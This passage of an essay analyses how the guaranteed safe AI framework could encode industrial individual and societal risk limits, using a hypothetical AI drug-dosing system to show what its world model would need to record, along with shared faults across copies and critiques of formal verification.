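The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues can express both constraints, though they do not write them themselves. In their formal definition, a specification gives each combination of AI system and world model a score between 0 and 1. The system qualifies if the verifier shows that the score is in a permitted range. For the individual limit, the score could be the highest P(Dᵢ) of anyone in the model, with a permitted range of 0 to a. For the societal limit, each n could have its own score, equal to F(n) capped at 1, with a permitted range of 0 to C(n).

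The framework also lets the world model contain a set of probability distributions when nobody knows which one is right. Both constraints should then hold for every distribution in the set. If the chance that a nurse notices a wrong dose could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the verifier has to use 50%.

The societal constraint has to limit the expected number of events, because the probability of at least one event can understate the risk. Suppose a fault with a probability of 10⁻⁶ a year would lead to 20 separate accidents with 10 deaths each. The probability of at least one such accident in a year is 10⁻⁶, but the expected number, F(10), is 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice what the old Dutch line allows.

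Limits have an advantage for AI that they lack for chemical plants, because an AI system that has met a limit has no reason to keep optimizing. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely for this reason. A system told to make expected deaths as low as possible would never reach that point, and might take extreme measures for tiny gains. People could still apply something like the ALARP duty when they decide whether to improve the system.

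A limit also needs a definition of what it means for the system to cause a death. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm in general, in which an action harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level for that situation and a different action would have led to a better outcome. This differs from comparing a person's total risk with their risk if nothing is done. Suppose 2% of patients with an illness would die without treatment, but with the dosing system, 1% die of the illness and 0.5% die of an overdose. The system lowers each patient's total risk from 2% to 1.5%, but its overdose risk alone is 5,000 times the Dutch individual limit.

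The industrial limits count deaths from accidents without subtracting lives saved, which is reasonable for neighbours who gain no safety from the plant. For patients, it would be better to limit the risk the system adds compared with the best available treatment. Otherwise a developer could meet the limit by refusing difficult cases, because the deaths of untreated patients would not count.

### What the world model has to record

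Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to be detailed enough to express the specification. They add that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but may predict less accurately. A model that covers only the total number of deaths, or only each person's probability of death, is not detailed enough to express both limits.

A model that contains only total deaths has no variable for person i, so nobody can write the individual limit in it. It does give a range. If M people use the system and the expected number of deaths is E, then

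E/M ≤ highest individual risk ≤ probability of at least one death

The highest individual risk is at least the average individual risk and at most the probability of at least one death. If the limit a is between these two figures, we cannot tell from the model whether the system complies.

A model that contains only each person's probability of death has no information about which deaths happen together, so nobody can write the societal limit in it. It too gives a range. Each event with n or more deaths adds at least n to the death toll, so n × F(n) cannot exceed E, and therefore

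F(n) ≤ E/n

For a criterion line with a slope of 1, limiting the expected number of deaths can be enough. If that number is at most 0.01 a year, F(n) is at most 0.01/n for every n, which is HSE's 2012 line. A developer could then prove compliance without knowing which deaths would happen together. This limit is strict, because a system with a million users could cause only one death a century on average. On the old Dutch line, which has a slope of 2, the same method would require expected deaths of at most 10⁻⁹ a year for a million users.

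To avoid this drawback, the world model needs the joint distribution of deaths. A million people have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of living and dying, too many to list a probability for each. A more practical model would list the causes that could affect many people at once, such as a faulty update or a mislabelled batch of the drug. For each cause, it would give a frequency and each person's probability of dying if it occurs, as analysts do in the table of scenarios for a chemical plant.

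The model also has to describe how the deaths from each cause depend on one another. It could treat them as independent once the cause has happened, if no other shared cause links them.

A plant's danger depends largely on where people are, so the analyst can record harm by location. The danger from a dosing system depends on things like a patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, so its world model would need a profile for each type of patient instead of a location.

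### A dosing system with a million patients

Suppose a million patients use the dosing system for a year, and count only deaths from wrong doses. The individual limit is 10⁻⁶ and the criterion line is the old Dutch one, 10⁻³/n² from 10 deaths upwards. The system could fail in three ways:

- It does not recognise a rare disorder that makes 100 patients clear the drug slowly. Each of them has a risk of 5 × 10⁻³, and everyone else has none.
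- It makes occasional, unrelated errors that give each patient an independent risk of 10⁻⁶.
- It has a shared fault with a probability of 10⁻⁶ that would kill every patient.

| Failure | Expected deaths | Average risk | Highest individual risk | Individual limit | Criterion line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disorder | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³ | exceeds it 5,000-fold | meets it |
| Unrelated errors | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | meets it | meets it |
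| Shared fault | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | meets it | exceeds it a billionfold |

With the rare disorder, the average risk is half the limit, but each affected patient would have a 1 in 200 chance of dying each year. Their deaths are separate, so they don't count as a large accident. Even if the analyst treated all of a year's deaths as one event, the chance of 10 or more would be only about 1 in 9 billion. From a model of total deaths, the analyst could tell only that the highest individual risk is between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.39, a range too wide to be useful.

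Unrelated errors and the shared fault give every patient the same risk, so a model of individual probabilities cannot be used to distinguish them. It only limits F(10), the frequency of events that kill ten or more people, to between 0 and 0.1 a year. The shared fault would meet HSE's 2001 criterion but, if HSE's 2012 line extends to a million deaths, would exceed that line by a factor of 100.

A specification that counted only expected deaths would favour the system that fails patients with the rare disorder, because it causes half as many deaths as either alternative. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) argues that it is not always appropriate to add up each person's harm, weighted by its probability. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) show in *Quantifying Harm* that this method can give counterintuitive answers. Halpern also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, so at least one of its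 authors knew of the problem.

### The most exposed patient

The developer probably does not know the names of the 100 patients, and new patients will arrive after the proof is complete. Regulators of industrial sites deal with a similar problem by assessing a hypothetical person, often the one most exposed to the hazard. A specification could do the same by setting a limit for every profile x in a defined set X:

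max P(death | profile x) ≤ a, over all x in X

The limit then applies to the maximum risk within any group, not the mean. Suppose the 100 patients belong to a group of 10,000 with kidney problems. The group's mean risk is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which would reveal that something is wrong but understate the worst risk by a factor of 100. The American nuclear objectives have the same weakness because they use the risk to an average individual near the plant.

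Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related method for modelling human behaviour. The world model could contain a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction of what each person will do, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. If the same method were applied to patients' physical characteristics, the developer could check every combination of age, weight and kidney function in a given range without data on any real patient.

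The difficult part is choosing the profiles. If they are too broad, the risk to the 100 patients is again averaged with the risk to others. If they include every detail of a patient's body, the probability of death approaches 0 or 1, and the limit would forbid any treatment that could ever kill anyone. A reasonable compromise is to include whatever a doctor or the system could find out before giving the dose. HSE similarly assesses nuclear plants by assuming lifestyles that lead to the highest "realistically conceivable" radiation doses, not the highest imaginable ones.

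HSE also checks whether real people fit the profile of the hypothetical person, and may require stricter measures if the existing ones don't protect them. A hospital could build this check into the dosing system, which would refer a case to a doctor when the patient falls outside the set X. This works only if the hospital measures the relevant characteristic, so the system would still miss patients with an undiagnosed disorder.

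Trials alone could not replace the world model here. Showing with 95% confidence that a profile's risk is below 10⁻⁶ a year would take about 3 million patient-years without a death from a wrong dose, or 30,000 years for a disorder with 100 patients.

### Which deaths form one event

The societal limit depends on how the analyst groups deaths. HSE describes societal risk as large numbers of people being killed "at one go". That is clear enough for an explosion, but less so for a software fault, which may kill people in different cities over several months.

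Suppose a faulty update has a probability of 10⁻⁴ a year and would kill one patient a week, in different hospitals, for a year. If the specification groups deaths by time and place, there are 52 accidents with one death each, and the criterion line does not apply to them. If it groups deaths by cause, there is one event with 52 deaths, whose probability meets HSE's 2012 line but is about 270 times the limit set by the old Dutch line.

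Grouping deaths by cause seems better for AI, because the deaths have a common origin that the developer could have corrected. But the rule needs a boundary, because every death from the system also results from the decision to release it, which would make all the deaths a single event. One workable rule would be to group the deaths that a single correction to the system, its data or its equipment would have prevented. An assessor can identify these deaths by removing the fault in a causal world model and calculating who would have survived.

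Some deaths will happen only if two faults occur together, such as a wrong sensor reading and a missing safety check. The analyst could count these deaths under both faults, which might overstate F(n) but would not understate it. A developer who wants to avoid arguing about how to group the deaths can use the bound F(n) ≤ E/n, which holds for any grouping in which each death belongs to one event.

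### Copies that fail together

Chemical plants have different equipment, staff and weather, so two distant plants rarely fail at the same moment for the same reason. Copies of one AI model are identical, so the same unusual input can produce the same mistake in all of them.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a copy of the dosing system for 1,000 patients, and each copy has a 10⁻⁶ chance a year of a fault that kills all the patients at its hospital. Each hospital meets HSE's 2012 line, which allows 10⁻⁵ a year for 1,000 deaths. If the faults are independent, the country can expect an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years. If all the copies share the fault, it can expect an accident that kills a million people once in a million years. Expected deaths are 1 a year in both cases, and an inspector who assesses one hospital at a time would see no difference.

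The world model therefore has to represent the shared software as a single variable that affects every hospital. If it draws a separate random fault for each copy, the verifier can produce a valid proof about a model that doesn't match reality. The specification should also apply to all the copies together, since the result can depend on whether they are assessed separately or as a group.

Shared faults weaken backup systems too. Two AI checkers that each miss 1 in 1,000 wrong doses would together miss one in a million if their mistakes were independent. But if they shared a tenth of their mistakes, they would miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

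A developer can also reduce the number of people at risk from a shared fault by releasing an update gradually. If the update first reaches 1% of patients and the hospitals detect the fault before the release goes further, the largest accident falls from a million deaths to 10,000. At a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, an accident of that size exactly meets HSE's 2012 line. The individual risk to the first 10,000 patients does not change, so only the societal limit gives the developer a reason to release the update this way. A gradual release would not help against a fault that stays hidden until every hospital has the update.

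### Slow harm and harm other than death

A slightly excessive dose might cause fatal liver disease ten years later. If the specification counts only deaths in the year of treatment, it misses this risk. It could instead count each death in the year of the dose that caused it, however late the death occurs.

That rule makes verification harder. Critics have argued that proofs about the physical world will hold only for short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's authors, suggests that short periods may be enough. The AI system would continue only while a simpler backup controller could still restore safety. For a yearly individual limit of 10⁻⁶, each day's proof would have to keep the risk to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Daily proofs could work for an overdose that doctors can reverse within hours, but for irreversible liver damage, the proof for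 one day's dose would have to cover the next ten years.

A further constraint on expected deaths would cover tiny risks spread over very many people, such as those from the chatbot with a billion users. The constraint needs no extra data, because a world model that can express the individual limit already contains each person's risk.

Neither limit covers harm that leaves people alive. Dalrymple and colleagues mention experts' fears that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity. A system that did so without killing anyone would meet both limits. For injuries, wrongful arrests and other harms to identifiable people, a specification could use the same pair of constraints, with a separate threshold for each kind of harm. The loss of free elections, however, happens to a whole society at once, so counting victims adds little. A direct limit on the probability of that outcome would be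 simpler, provided somebody could define the outcome precisely.

### When the world model is wrong

The most common criticism of the proposal is that proving a property of a model does not guarantee that it holds in the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem, because the developer must then show that the world model matches reality.

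Better proof tools do not remove this difficulty. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes world models written as programs that exactly reproduce a given set of rules. Any remaining error is then in the specification or in perception, the step from the real world to the program's symbols. For example, a dosing system could calculate correctly but use another patient's blood test.

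Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that high accuracy isn't enough either. A model that is right about 999,900 of the million patients is 99.99% accurate but could still miss everyone with the rare disorder. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models whose error developers can measure. For the individual limit, developers would have to measure that error for each profile, not just on average.

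Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for error in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε = 10⁻⁶, the chance that the model is wrong at some point in a year could be as high as 3.65 × 10⁻⁴.

Suppose each patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying if the world model is wrong. This adds at most about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ to each person's yearly risk, which could still fit within the individual limit of 10⁻⁶. But the same model guides every patient's treatment, so a single error would kill about 1,000 of the million patients. Such an error could be 36 times as frequent as HSE's 2012 line allows for 1,000 deaths, and 365,000 times as frequent as the old Dutch line allows. Because an error in the world model is a shared fault, proving that the system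 meets the societal limit requires a much more reliable model than proving that it meets the individual one.

The reply to critics accepts that no model is perfect but argues that a guarantee only needs a model that errs on the safe side. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. The reply proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the virus if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The reply also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup when they diverge.

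Building cautious assumptions into the world model works well when it is clear which assumptions are cautious, as it is for making viruses. In medicine this is often unclear. If the model assumes that every patient clears a drug as slowly as the slowest known case, the system will avoid overdoses but give most patients too little, and some may die of their illness. The developer would need to model both dangers accurately.

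The reply also concedes that the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains better than chatbots. It is less suitable where outcomes depend on individual people's actions, unless a statistical regularity such as the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate. This exception is of limited use for risk limits, because the law of large numbers makes averages predictable when people's outcomes are mostly independent. The individual limit concerns the person farthest from the average, and outcomes are not independent in the events that the societal limit covers.
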